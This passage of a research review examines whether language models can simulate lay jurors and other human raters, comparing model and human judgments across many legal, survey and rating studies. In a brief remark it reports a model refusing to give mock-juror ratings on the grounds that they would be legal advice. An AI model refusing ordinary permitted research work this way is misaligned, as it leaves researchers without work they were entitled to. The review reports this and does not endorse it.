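Most of Claude's error came from the two versions, out of four, in which a blank or "the other person" replaced William's name in the confession. Claude averaged just under 2 on these, while people averaged about 6, judging from the overall figures. When the confession named William or implicated him by inference, Claude's average was within about half a point of the human one.

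Claude's explanations show why. In one, it wrote that the statement does not name William and so provides no evidence against him. Most people seem to have inferred that William was the partner, because George admits to robbing someone with a partner and only one other man is sitting at the defence table.

A court would want a proxy to reproduce this kind of lay reasoning. Whether the jury may hear such a confession depends on how strongly jurors will connect it to the other defendant. In 2023 the Supreme Court allowed a confession that referred to the other defendant as "the other person", finding the phrase indirect enough. A judge who consulted Claude would have found support for that view, but the mock jurors' ratings count against it.

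Claude's answer is hard to attribute to a strong model's accuracy, since the inference is sound and most people made it. A more likely cause is training that encourages caution about accusing anyone. Claude also refused most often in the early trials, usually on the grounds that a rating would be legal advice. But Harrington and Stillwell could not look inside the model to check whether training was the cause.

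### A small model trained on jurors' answers

Harrington and Stillwell then built their own juror model by further training Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters that is far less capable than the three chatbots, on their roughly 1,200 human answers. On several questions, its answers no longer differed significantly from the human ones. Its error fell from 40% to less than 10% for some demographic groups, and they mention an average error of 0.31 points.

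The small model's error of 0.31 and GPT-4.1's 2.52 cannot measure the same thing, so they don't show that the small model is more accurate. Individual ratings lie 2.03 points from the mean on average, and demographic traits explain little of that variation. A model using only those traits could not predict individual answers to within 0.31 points unless it had memorised the answers. The 0.31 is probably the distance from average ratings, which are much easier to predict.

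The training method also limits what the model could learn about disagreement among jurors. The researchers paired each question with the mean or most common human answer, so the training rewarded the typical response, and the simulated jurors do not represent the public's range of views.

The researchers also had no validation split, a set of answers kept out of training and used for testing. The model was trained on four confessions and then rated the same four, so a table of the average human rating for each confession might have done as well. To show that the model had learned how jurors read confessions, the researchers would have to test it on a fifth one. They plan to collect more than 5,000 answers and set some aside, which would at least show how well the model predicts new people's answers.

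The result also does not show that a weak model is a better starting point, because Harrington and Stillwell did not give a stronger model the same training. They chose Mistral because it was open and answered without refusing. In SimBench, too, training on human choices improved base models more than extra size did.

### Reactions to defendants and victims

None of these comparisons includes two sizes of the same model. The JuryBench benchmark in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) comes closer, because its 20 models include cheaper and more expensive versions from the same companies. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 disputed criminal cases, which a practising lawyer reviewed. Each model then played twelve jurors, ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and chose a verdict with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. Wu scored the verdicts from 0, for not guilty,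 to 15, for the most serious crime.

Twelve Americans without legal training did the same for 25 of the cases. The table shows how much harsher the verdicts became after the statement, and how often they did not change.

| | Average increase in severity | Verdicts unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.29 | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.11 | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −0.12 | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.39 | 72% |
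| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.29 | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.51 | 75% |

People became slightly harsher, most often because they took remorse as a sign of guilt. The smallest OpenAI model, the middle Anthropic model and the larger DeepSeek model came closest to people's change in severity, so the match did not depend consistently on size. The smallest models from OpenAI and Anthropic came closest to people in how often they changed a verdict, but Anthropic's smallest, Haiku, was only one percentage point closer than Opus.

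With only 12 people and 25 cases, the human average could easily be off by 0.2, which is enough to change the ranking of the OpenAI models. The human participants also placed themselves near the political centre, while Wu had spread the simulated jurors evenly across the spectrum.

Wu found that most models were more lenient after the statement when the defendant's background suited the juror's politics. The human answers could not confirm this, partly because none of the participants held strong views. Wu adds that people who read a case as text easily overlook the defendant's background. If so, a simulated juror may give weight to written details that a real juror would miss, and a lawyer rehearsing a case with it would worry about the wrong facts.

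In a smaller study, *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) gave five models short stories based on earlier experiments with people. The models included two versions of ChatGPT 5, "Thinking", which reasons before it answers, and "Instant", which does not. One story tests whether readers think better of someone's character merely because she has suffered harm. In the human experiment, people rated victims 0.5 points higher on a 9-point scale. Instant rated a student 0.9 points higher when a classmate broke her iPad, and Thinking rated her 1.4 points higher.

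Instant was also closer to people in how a company's prestige affected the compensation it demanded. It asked for twice as much from a prestigious company as from an ordinary one, while Thinking asked for 1.6 times as much and the ratio in human cases was three. Thinking was closer on the influence of an expert witness's university, which shifted Thinking's rating of a death sentence by 0.6 points, Instant's by 0.3 and people's by 1.5.

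Liu averaged about ten answers per condition, and Thinking's compensation awards ranged from $8 million to $35 million, so chance could explain any of these gaps. The models also showed no sign of the human tendency to think less of a sexual assault victim who had at first consented to intimacy. But both versions of ChatGPT gave the victim the maximum rating of 9 with and without that detail, so the scale may have hidden a difference.

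### Why product comparisons cannot isolate scale

Across these studies, reasoning models were sometimes closer to people and sometimes further away. Among the models Sun and colleagues tested, o1-preview had the spread of responses closest to that of people, but its average was the furthest from theirs. In the confession study, GPT-4.1 matched people more closely than Claude and Gemini, which both ran in their reasoning modes. Harrington and Stillwell suggest that Claude and Gemini overthought the task. That is possible, but overthinking alone would not explain why they erred in opposite directions.

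As in the survey comparisons, models from different companies differ in much besides size. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish how many parameters their current models have or how much computation went into training them. Names such as "Nano" and "Opus" indicate price levels rather than sizes. A company may also train its small model on a large model's answers, or release the two models months apart with different post-training, as the version numbers of Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 suggest. If the small model judges more like a juror, nobody outside the company can tell which difference is responsible.

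A proper test would use several open-weight models from one family, all with the same post-training, personas and temperature. It would give them a trial that several hundred people had already judged, and compare the models' verdicts with the people's, looking at the whole spread as well as the average. The survey researchers have run roughly this kind of test, but none of the juror studies described here has.

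Lawyers who buy simulated jurors have even less evidence of their accuracy, because the sellers rarely publish tests. In 2025, Schweitzer and Salerno tried commercial AI jurors on two cases. According to the passage quoted in Holland & Hart's *Should AI Jurors Assess Your Case*, the predictions differed widely from human decisions and from one another, and even the same product was inconsistent. Holland & Hart, a law firm, recommends experienced jury consultants instead. But *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026) points out that few studies have tested whether consultants predict jurors better than chance, and that the results are mixed. Simulated jurors may therefore be no worse than consultants, even if they predict poorly.

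### From single verdicts to a jury's decision

All the experiments above record individual jurors' opinions before any discussion. In most American criminal trials, twelve jurors must then reach a unanimous verdict, and their deliberations depend on how they were divided at the start.

Variance collapse is a bigger problem in a simulated jury than in a survey. If each juror independently had a 49% chance of favouring conviction, the average among the students, all twelve would agree from the start only about once in 2,000 trials. If each had a 1% chance, about the rate at which Claude 3.5 Sonnet convicted, they would agree in almost nine trials out of ten, so most simulated juries would have nothing to deliberate about. Personas might restore some disagreement, but only if the model makes people with different lives disagree about the same evidence as often as they really do.

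Models did deliberate in an October 2025 demonstration at the University of North Carolina. ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok discussed a mock trial they had followed and acquitted the teenage defendant, as UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* reports. A judge had convicted the defendant in the real case on which the exercise was based. The difference in verdicts is little evidence of how well models stand in for laypeople, because a judge is an expert and no lay jury heard the same evidence.

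Eisha Jain, a law professor who joined the panel afterwards, objected that real jurors talk about the few things in a case that touch on their own experience, rather than as if they were setting out arguments. *From Brainstorming to Juror?*, a comment on AI in the courtroom, describes a gap much like Claude's with the redacted confession. The AI jurors it discusses seemed to ignore whether the defendant knew the other people involved in the crime, and what that might imply.

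## Whether models judge more like laypeople or experts

Researchers can tell whether a model judges more like laypeople or experts only by putting the same questions to all three. Few have done so, partly because experts' time is expensive.

The comparison matters in law because courts often ask how a "reasonable person" would see a matter, and a model that has learned from thousands of court rulings might answer as a lawyer would. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) tested this by repeating three published experiments with models from eight companies, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. The models played invented people with a described age, politics, income and temperament. Each version of a case ran in a separate session, so a model could not adjust one answer to fit another.

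### Negligence and consent

The first experiment tests judgments of whether someone who skipped a safety precaution was negligent. Legal textbooks teach students to weigh the cost of the precaution against the harm it would prevent, and to treat common practice only as evidence. In the original study, by Christopher Jaeger, laypeople instead relied mainly on common practice. On a 21-point scale, they judged the person 5.0 points more harshly if 90% of people took the precaution than if 10% did. They were only 1.1 points harsher when the precaution was cheap than when it was expensive, and that difference could be due to chance.

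Six of the seven models in this experiment also gave more weight to common practice than to cost. The average effects were 9.7 points for common practice and 4.4 for cost, so relative to common practice, cost counted about twice as much for the models as for people. Arbel suggests that the models' extra weight on cost may come from legal texts, or that Jaeger's study was too small to measure a real effect of cost. The second explanation is hard to exclude. If we scale down both model effects so that the one for common practice matches people's, the effect of cost is 2.3 points, within the margin of error of the human figure.

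In the second experiment, by Roseanna Sommers, a customer buys something only to earn reward points and plans to give the item away. The clerk lies either about what the item is or about the points. People said the lie about the points mattered more to the customer (6.3 against 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7), yet they also thought he had consented more fully in that case (4.7 against 3.7). Under legal doctrine, a lie that matters more should do more to undermine consent. On each question, seven of the eight models also gave higher ratings for the lie about the points. But their consent ratings were low in both cases, averaging 2.4 and 2.1.

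Neither experiment included lawyers. Arbel uses the textbook rule to represent expert judgment, but lawyers answering a questionnaire may share the intuition that the textbook rejects. The results are good evidence that models do more than repeat doctrine, but they don't show whether the models are closer to laypeople than to lawyers.

### A hidden fee

The third experiment can show whether models judge more like laypeople or experts, because Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers had put the same case to laypeople and to people with legal training. In the case, a consumer signs up for a service after a salesperson and a flyer both promise that it has no fees. He then finds that the company charges $2.99 each time it processes a payment, which only the fine print allows. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how far he had consented to the fee, how fair it was, and how likely a court was to enforce it.

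Laypeople saw more consent than the legally trained respondents and thought a court was more likely to enforce the fee. They may also have found the fee fairer, but that difference was not statistically significant. Both human samples were small. Arbel describes the legally trained respondents in the text as being at Harvard and Yale law schools, but in a note as 92 clerks in California courts, so it is unclear how much legal practice they had.

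All eight models rated enforcement highest, consent in the middle and fairness lowest. Arbel counts this as a sign of lay reasoning, but the legally trained respondents gave the same order, so it cannot separate the two groups. The average ratings can. If a model's averages for consent, fairness and enforcement are c, f and e, and a human group's are c′, f′ and e′, the distance between them is

√((c − c′)² + (f − f′)² + (e − e′)²)

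By this measure, five of the eight models were closer to the laypeople, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium were closer to the legally trained respondents. Eight coin tosses produce at least five heads 36% of the time, so the count is no evidence that models generally judge more like laypeople.

The average combines three questions with different results. On enforcement, the models' ratings did not differ reliably from the laypeople's. On consent, they fell about midway between the two groups. On fairness, they were clearly lower than the laypeople's, though they varied a lot between models.

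The count of five also comes from models role-playing people who had been described to them. When Arbel removed the descriptions, six of the eight models moved away from the lay answers, by about 0.3 points per question on average. This difference was barely statistically significant. The descriptions did not reliably change the models' distance from the legally trained group.

The set of models provides very little evidence about scale, because no two belong to the same family. Nearness to the lawyers also did not track capability. Of the three models nearer to the lawyers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the most capable of 2025, but Mistral Medium was not. GPT-5 Chat was nearer to the laypeople. Mistral Medium had also been the closest of all the models to lay judgment in the negligence experiment. Whether a model is nearer to laypeople or lawyers seems to depend on the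 case as much as on the model.

### Raters of text

Researchers who use models to rate text have more data from both experts and non-experts, though the two groups have seldom rated the same items. In June 2024 Bavaresco and colleagues released JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets of human ratings, and tested 11 models on it. On graded scales, every model's ratings correlated better with those of non-experts than with those of experts.

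Comparing the two groups is difficult because they mostly rated different things. Non-experts judged, for example, whether a remark was plausible in a telephone conversation, while experts scored translations. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.66 for the telephone remarks, and at 0.63 and 0.54 for two sets of translations from 2020. A single person's ratings correlated with the pooled human ratings at 0.80 for the remarks, and at 0.81 and 0.62 for the translations. GPT-4o therefore reached 83% of the single-person figure on the remarks, and 78% and 87% on the translations, so it did not clearly match either group better. On two further sets of translations, from 2023, none of the six models with the most complete answers had a correlation above 0.23. Such sets lower the average correlation with experts, whatever the reason for the poor fit.

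Bavaresco and colleagues give separate results for the experts and crowd workers who judged the safety of one set of chatbot conversations. Here the models no longer lean clearly toward one group. Three of the six were slightly closer to the experts, two were slightly closer to the crowd workers, and one was equally far from both. All six performed at about chance level or worse, which the paper attributes partly to safety training, so this set can't settle whether models judge more like laypeople or experts.

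In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (October 2024), Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with those of laypeople and experts. They wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 answer each one. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each question in their own field, as did ten laypeople per field and GPT-4. GPT-4 agreed with the laypeople 80% of the time in both fields, with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%.

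These percentages rest on few questions. GPT-4's figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that each of the 25 questions in each field counted once. If so, GPT-4 agreed with the laypeople on 20 questions in each field, and with the specialists on 16 in one and 15 in the other. Across both fields, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. Szymanski and colleagues report a far smaller probability, perhaps because they counted every rater's answer separately. Telling GPT-4 to act as a specialist raised its agreement with the specialists by 4 points and lowered its agreement with the laypeople by 4 points, which would be a change of one question in each comparison.

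The written explanations support the result. Specialists identified wrong or harmful advice, such as an answer about the ketogenic diet that one dietitian thought understated its dangers for someone with diabetes. GPT-4 often missed such errors and praised answers for their detail, which it treated as a form of clarity. The psychologists preferred short answers because too much information can worry a patient.

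Szymanski and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 learned to judge like laypeople from preference training, in which most raters are laypeople. If they are right, this resemblance has little to do with a lack of ability. A much stronger model trained on the same kind of ratings could learn to judge the same way, and a weak base model would not.

### Emotional support and noisy labels

A newer study, *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. It examined a chatbot's replies to people who had written about their troubles on Reddit, measuring how far each reply soothed the writer, offered another way to see the situation, or endorsed the writer's account of who was to blame. Two recent models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the replies, as did two people from a university counselling programme and 94 American adults, about three of whom scored each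 reply.

The models agreed well with the two trained raters and much less with the laypeople. But the laypeople hardly agreed with one another, and that alone lowers any measured agreement with them, because even a perfect proxy cannot match the random part of people's answers.

A standard correction estimates how much agreement the noise has hidden. If single raters agree at a level R, the average of k raters has a reliability of

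R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

and the agreement we observe is roughly the true agreement multiplied by √R_k. For soothing, lay raters agreed at 0.27, so the average of three has a reliability of 0.53. Even a perfect model would then reach only about 0.73. The models reached 0.41 on average, which implies a true agreement of about 0.57. The table applies the same steps to all three behaviours.

| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
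| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained raters with each other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Lay raters with each other | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Models with trained raters | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Models with lay raters | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Models with trained raters, corrected | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Models with lay raters, corrected | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.81 |

After the correction, the models are still closer to the trained raters than to laypeople on soothing and reframing, but by less on soothing than the raw figures suggest. On endorsing, the difference almost disappears, though this result is very uncertain because the lay agreement of 0.08 could easily be zero. The same correction puts the agreement between laypeople and trained raters on endorsing at 1.19, which is impossible, so the true lay reliability is probably higher than 0.08.

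Noise cannot explain the 2024 result on diet and mental health, since it would have lowered GPT-4's agreement with laypeople, if anything. The raters' tasks better explain the difference. Szymanski and colleagues asked which answer was better overall, while Chi and colleagues gave everyone definitions drawn up with a clinical psychologist. Current models can apply an expert's definitions to a text, but this is little evidence of which reply they would prefer. The laypeople in the emotional support study found friend-style and therapist-style replies about equally helpful, although the friend-style replies endorsed the writer's view more. Chi and colleagues did not ask the models how helpful the replies were, which is where a preference like the laypeople's would appear.

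Their expert side is also thin, with two trainees or graduates of one programme and 60 replies that both had rated.

### What changes with scale

If larger models moved from lay towards expert judgment, their agreement with experts should rise faster than their agreement with laypeople. One pair of models in JUDGE-BENCH shows this pattern. Mixtral 8x22B has about three times as many parameters as Mixtral 8x7B, and it agreed with experts far more on the 2020 translations, at 0.51 against 0.20 for German and 0.48 against 0.25 for Chinese into English. Its agreement with non-experts on the telephone remarks was only a little higher, at 0.63 against 0.56. But the smaller model had much more room to improve on translation, and the gains on the 2023 translations were only 0.06 and 0.04.

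Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin ran a larger test of model size in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (November 2026). Counterspeech means replying to a hateful message with arguments against it instead of removing it. They had 12 open-weight models from six families, with 7 billion to 141 billion parameters, judge such replies for relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and whether someone could post them unedited. Five hate speech researchers had rated the same replies.

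The models in Alali and colleagues' study agreed little with experts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, none exceeded 0.25 when choosing between two replies to the same message. On this task, the larger model in a family agreed with experts more than the smaller one in 46 of 72 comparisons, which is more than chance would explain, but the differences were small. When given no examples, small models averaged 0.16 on coherence and large ones 0.21. When the models instead scored each reply separately, the larger models' advantage was no longer statistically significant. Overall, larger models were slightly closer to experts, but because the study had no lay raters, it doesn't show whether they were also further from lay judgment.

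In *SwiLTra-Bench* (Niklaus, Merane and colleagues, 2025), larger models were no better than smaller ones at matching expert judgments of Swiss legal translations. Legal scholars scored 400 translations of statutes and case summaries from 0 to 100, and four models scored them too. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini tied, with an average correlation of 0.41 with the experts' scores. Google's small Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 0.33 and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.27. When each model used its best set-up, the smaller model led by 0.03 for OpenAI and 0.20 for Google. OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, matched the experts so badly that Niklaus and colleagues left them out, even though o1 was one of the best translators in the study.

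Disagreement between the experts does not explain why the larger judges failed to outperform the smaller ones. Two scholars scored each translation, and they agreed moderately, at 0.56 for statutes and 0.41 for case summaries. By the same correction as above, a perfect judge could reach correlations of about 0.85 and 0.76, so the larger judges had plenty of room to improve. Telling the judge to deduct points for errors, under a scheme like the scholars', raised the average correlation from about 0.33 to 0.42.

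These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and judging a translation against an official version may not need much ability. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested models on a harder task. Given 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, models had to say which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. The researchers had first discussed their disagreements, and the paper kept only pairs on which they held strong views. It estimates that an experienced researcher would agree with these verdicts 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

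With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points, so it is barely distinguishable from guessing. Although Fable 5 is far more capable than the models in the Swiss study, it scored 17 points below the estimate for an experienced researcher, so it still lacks expert taste, at least in this field.

A commenter on the online version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had made a serious effort. According to the commenter, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote very little reasoning and could not search the web. More effort might raise the models' scores, but it might also change the researchers' verdicts.

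### Judgments that belong to neither group

Asking whether a model is closer to laypeople or to experts assumes that judgments lie on a line between the two groups, but a model's judgments may not. Suppose laypeople rate the hidden fee 4 for consent, 3 for fairness and 5 for enforcement, and lawyers rate it 3, 3 and 4. The two groups are 1.4 apart. A model that answers 3.5, 3 and 4.5 is halfway between them. A model that answers 3.6, 1 and 4.6 is 2.1 from the laypeople and 2.2 from the lawyers. Arbel's measure would count it as nearer to laypeople, although its largest difference from both groups is its fairness rating, which is two points lower than theirs.

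Something like this may have happened in the real experiments. The models' low fairness ratings could mean they were closer to the legally trained respondents, but the two human groups hardly differed on that question. In the experiment with the lying clerk, the models attributed about half as much consent as people did. Arbel speculates that safety training makes models less likely to say that a deceived person consented. A model with that tendency would be a poor proxy for both the public and lawyers.

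Experts vary in how much they differ from laypeople. In 2025 Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case that 31 US federal judges and a group of law students had already decided for an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether precedent supported the lower court. Sympathy swayed the judges but precedent did not, while the students and GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy. GPT-4o therefore resembled people with legal training but little practice. The experiments did not include laypeople, who might well have sided with the judges.

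The counterspeech study offers the best evidence that models share a judgment of their own. Alali and colleagues measured how much OLMo 2 32B, which was among the closest models to the experts, agreed with each of the other 11 models. When it chose between replies to the same message, its agreement was 0.39 on average with the other models and 0.11 with the experts. It also agreed more with larger models. On coherence, again without examples, its agreement was 0.28 higher with the large models than with the small ones (0.72 versus 0.44), but the large models were only 0.05 closer to the experts than the small ones.

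Part of that rise could come from larger models making fewer random errors, which would raise their agreement with everyone by about the same proportion. Going from small to large models multiplied agreement with experts by 1.35 and agreement with OLMo by 1.63, so fewer random errors could explain a good part of the convergence, but seemingly not all of it.

Noise in the experts' ratings might explain why the models agree with each other so much better than with the experts, but the noise would have to be extreme. For a true agreement of 0.72 to appear as 0.21, the experts' labels would need a reliability of about 0.09, roughly that of a single layperson trying to identify endorsement in the emotional support study. The way Alali and colleagues built the comparison must also have lowered the agreement between models and experts. The experts had scored each reply separately and gave 95% of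 them a 1 or a 2 out of 5 for coherence, so half of the pairs were ties. A model that detects a small difference between tied replies will disagree with the experts, even if it is right.

In the emotional support study, by contrast, there is little sign that the models share standards that differ from people's. Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with each other at 0.75 to 0.78, and their corrected agreement with the trained raters was 0.74 to 0.85. Detailed definitions may make a model less likely to apply its own standards. The TASTE results are consistent with this, since the models there had to choose the preferable proposal without such definitions. However, guessing could also explain those results.

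Models may judge by a lenient standard of their own. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell good research ideas from bad ones, Llama 3.3 70B accepted every proposal that experts had judged sound but rejected only 5% of those they had judged unsound. With a more aggressive prompt, it rejected 56% of the unsound proposals, but also about a quarter of the sound ones. Because the model's threshold changes so much with the wording of the prompt, it is hard to attribute to either lay or expert judgment.

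A researcher without human raters could easily mistake this kind of shared judgment for a lay one by checking one model's lay ratings against a second model's and taking their agreement as confirmation. On whether a reply to a hateful message could be posted unedited, agreement between OLMo 2 32B and Qwen2.5 72B reached 0.75. OLMo's agreement with experts on the same question never exceeded 0.04, and no one has collected laypeople's answers to it.

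## Whether a strong model can be told to judge like a layperson

A strong model that judges by its own standards may still be able to judge by a layperson's when asked. The last premise of the argument for weaker models is that strong models cannot do this. If they can, a developer who wants to know how laypeople would judge the two melatonin answers has no reason to look for a weak model.

To get a strong model to judge like a layperson, the developer could describe a person and have the model answer as that person, or tell it to ignore what it has learned about pharmacology. The developer could also ask what percentage of adults would choose each answer, show the model how real people answered similar questions, or train it further on such answers.

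### Personas and instructions to lack knowledge

Persona prompts tend to produce stereotypes. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) asked 346 people how likely they were to read various acclaimed books, and had five models answer for the same political groups. Real Democrats said "very unlikely" 33% of the time, compared with 13% for simulated Democrats. But in the legal vignettes, personas moved most models slightly closer to lay answers.

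Getting a model to act as if it doesn't know something is harder. Instructions to act as a weak student barely changed most models' exam scores, although some Gemma models did make convincing mistakes. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) had models play users who ask a chatbot a multiple-choice question, and the chatbot replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. A person who had to ask usually wouldn't know the answer, but GPT-4o gave one in 61% of conversations, compared with 20% for GPT-4o-mini. The rates for Llama assistant models were 37% with 8 billion parameters and 22% with 1 billion. This is a point in favour of smaller models, though nobody measured how often real people would guess in the same position.

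*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) argues that base models also struggle to "unknow" things. Base models reproduce many typical human errors, but less often than people make them. Kang and colleagues are exploring a remedy but have not reported results. In their approach, a second model estimates how likely a person with a given background is to know a fact. If the estimate is 30%, the simulated person may use the fact 30% of the time.

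*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) is the largest test of such instructions. They compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games, such as haggling over a price or deciding whether to trust a seller who may lie. For each decision, they recorded the probability each model gave each option. The base model's probabilities matched people's choices more closely in 213 of 235 comparisons.

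In two of the games, Shapira and colleagues also varied the instructions. Base models predicted people better than their own chatbot versions in 101 of 106 comparisons with the standard prompt, 104 of 109 when the prompt cast the model as a naive player, and 105 of 108 when it asked what a human would do. Neither instruction made up for the effect of post-training. The base models' lead also grew with model size. In bargaining, the typical difference in correlation rose from 0.22 for models below 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. These figures compare each chatbot only with its own base version, so they don't show that small chatbots predicted people better than large ones.

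The result reversed for one-off decisions, where post-trained models did better than base models in 57 of 71 comparisons on single-round games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training moves a model towards how people ought to act, which in simple cases is close to how they do act. Choosing between two melatonin answers is also a one-off decision, so the base models' advantage in long games may not carry over to it.

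### Describing answers and sampling them

Shapira and colleagues judged every model by its next-token probabilities, which are a poor measure of what a chatbot has learned about people. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o the shares of answers it should reproduce, such as 70% A and 30% B. When asked for one answer at a time, it answered A in all 200 tries. They repeated this with five sets of shares and seven other prompts, some of which pointed out the bias or guided the model through a random draw, and the average total variation distance from the target stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. The distance fell to 0.03 when GPT-4o listed 20 answers at once or stated percentages.

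The prompt behind the 0.03 result already contained the shares, so the model only had to repeat them. A second test, on 100 questions from Pew surveys, is more informative because the model had to supply the shares itself. When GPT-4o answered as 100 different personas, its answers were 0.46 from the real ones. When it was asked once for the percentages, with no personas, it came closer, at 0.22. Personas copied from the actual respondents to each question did no better than the standard set.

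The cause lies in how the model scores its options. If A and B have scores s(A) and s(B), and the temperature is T, the odds of A over B are

exp((s(A) − s(B)) / T)

At a temperature of 1, a 70/30 split needs a gap in scores of about 0.85, the same as in the reward model's formula. Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14.75 in GPT-4o, which makes the odds about 2.5 million to one. Producing a 70/30 split from that gap would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2.

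Post-training widens the gap between describing and sampling. In OLMo 2, a family of open models, the distance from the target shares was 0.24 for the base model and rose at each stage of post-training, reaching 0.44. More knowledge alone did not have this effect. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the distance was 0.20 for the ordinary base model, 0.17 for a version that Alibaba had trained on trillions more tokens without teaching it to follow instructions, and 0.54 for the chatbot.

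Small chatbots have the same fault. On the Pew questions, three chatbots with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave answers that were 0.44 to 0.53 away from the public's when they answered as personas, and 0.24 to 0.29 away when they stated percentages. A developer would therefore gain little by replacing GPT-4o with a weaker chatbot. The fault also doesn't simply grow with capability. In the test with given shares, GPT-5.4's single answers were 0.29 from the target on average, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o.

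### A good predictor and a poor role-player

Suppose a strong model has learned that 65% of adults would choose Answer A about melatonin, including 60% of graduates and 70% of people who left school early. If asked what percentage of adults would choose A, it gives about 65%. If asked to answer as each of 100 personas, it gives each persona's most likely answer, which is always A. Each answer is a sensible guess about that persona, but 100% of the simulated public chooses A, compared with 65% of the real public, a distance of 0.35.

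Jang and colleagues put some pairs of persona and question to GPT-4o 50 times each, and for 57% of the pairs it gave the same answer every time. This is a problem because a persona with six demographic traits stands for thousands of people who disagree, and the model gives only their most common view. The repetition would be realistic if each persona stood for one person, since a real person would also give much the same answer every time.

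More knowledge improves a model's estimates of how a group would answer, but doesn't necessarily improve its role-play of the group's members. Meister and colleagues asked five models to state what percentage of a group would give each answer, and also to write 30 answers as if from members of that group. The table shows the average distance from the real answers on opinion surveys and book preferences.

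| Model | Stated shares | List of 30 answers | Extra error in the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 21% |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | 21% |
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | 44% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 35% |
| Even split | 0.363 | | |

Part of the extra error is unavoidable, because even a sample of 30 real answers would differ from the full survey by about 0.12. This affects every model equally, so it can't explain the differences between them. Opus, the larger Anthropic model, stated the shares more accurately than Haiku but wrote a slightly worse list. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on both tasks, and the gap between its two results is larger only because its stated shares improved more than its list did. The Olmo models in the survey comparison showed the same pattern as the Anthropic pair.

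*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) found that the top answer in a model's stated shares differed from the answer it would give as a member of the group on 37% of World Values Survey questions. Neither was more often right, and both averaged 0.79 on a scale that gives partial credit for near misses, so the model does not simply have the right answer and fail to give it. The stated shares were better because they showed how much people disagree, though they slightly overstated the disagreement. On a scale from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even split, people averaged 0.75, the stated shares 0.85 and the models' own answer probabilities 0.32.

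A developer who needs individual answers can have the model estimate the share of people who would give each answer, then draw answers at random in those proportions. This restores the variety on one question, but drawing separately for each question loses the links between one person's answers. Jang and colleagues kept the personas but shuffled the answer options and reworded the question each time. The distance fell from 0.46 to 0.36, and differences between Democrats and Republicans also came closer to the real ones. Asking for percentages still gave a much lower distance, 0.22.

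### Real answers as examples and as training data

Putting a few real results in the prompt helps more than describing the group. Meister and colleagues gave each model the actual answer shares for the five most similar questions. This worked better than persona prompts for every model except GPT-3.5, and it removed much of the stereotyping about who reads books. The same examples helped crowd workers who were guessing other people's answers. Their guesses were an average distance of 0.250 from the actual shares, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated shares and 0.259 for GPT-3.5's. By 2024, the stronger models already predicted groups' answers slightly better than people did, although people are easy to outperform because they are poor judges of what their political opponents think.

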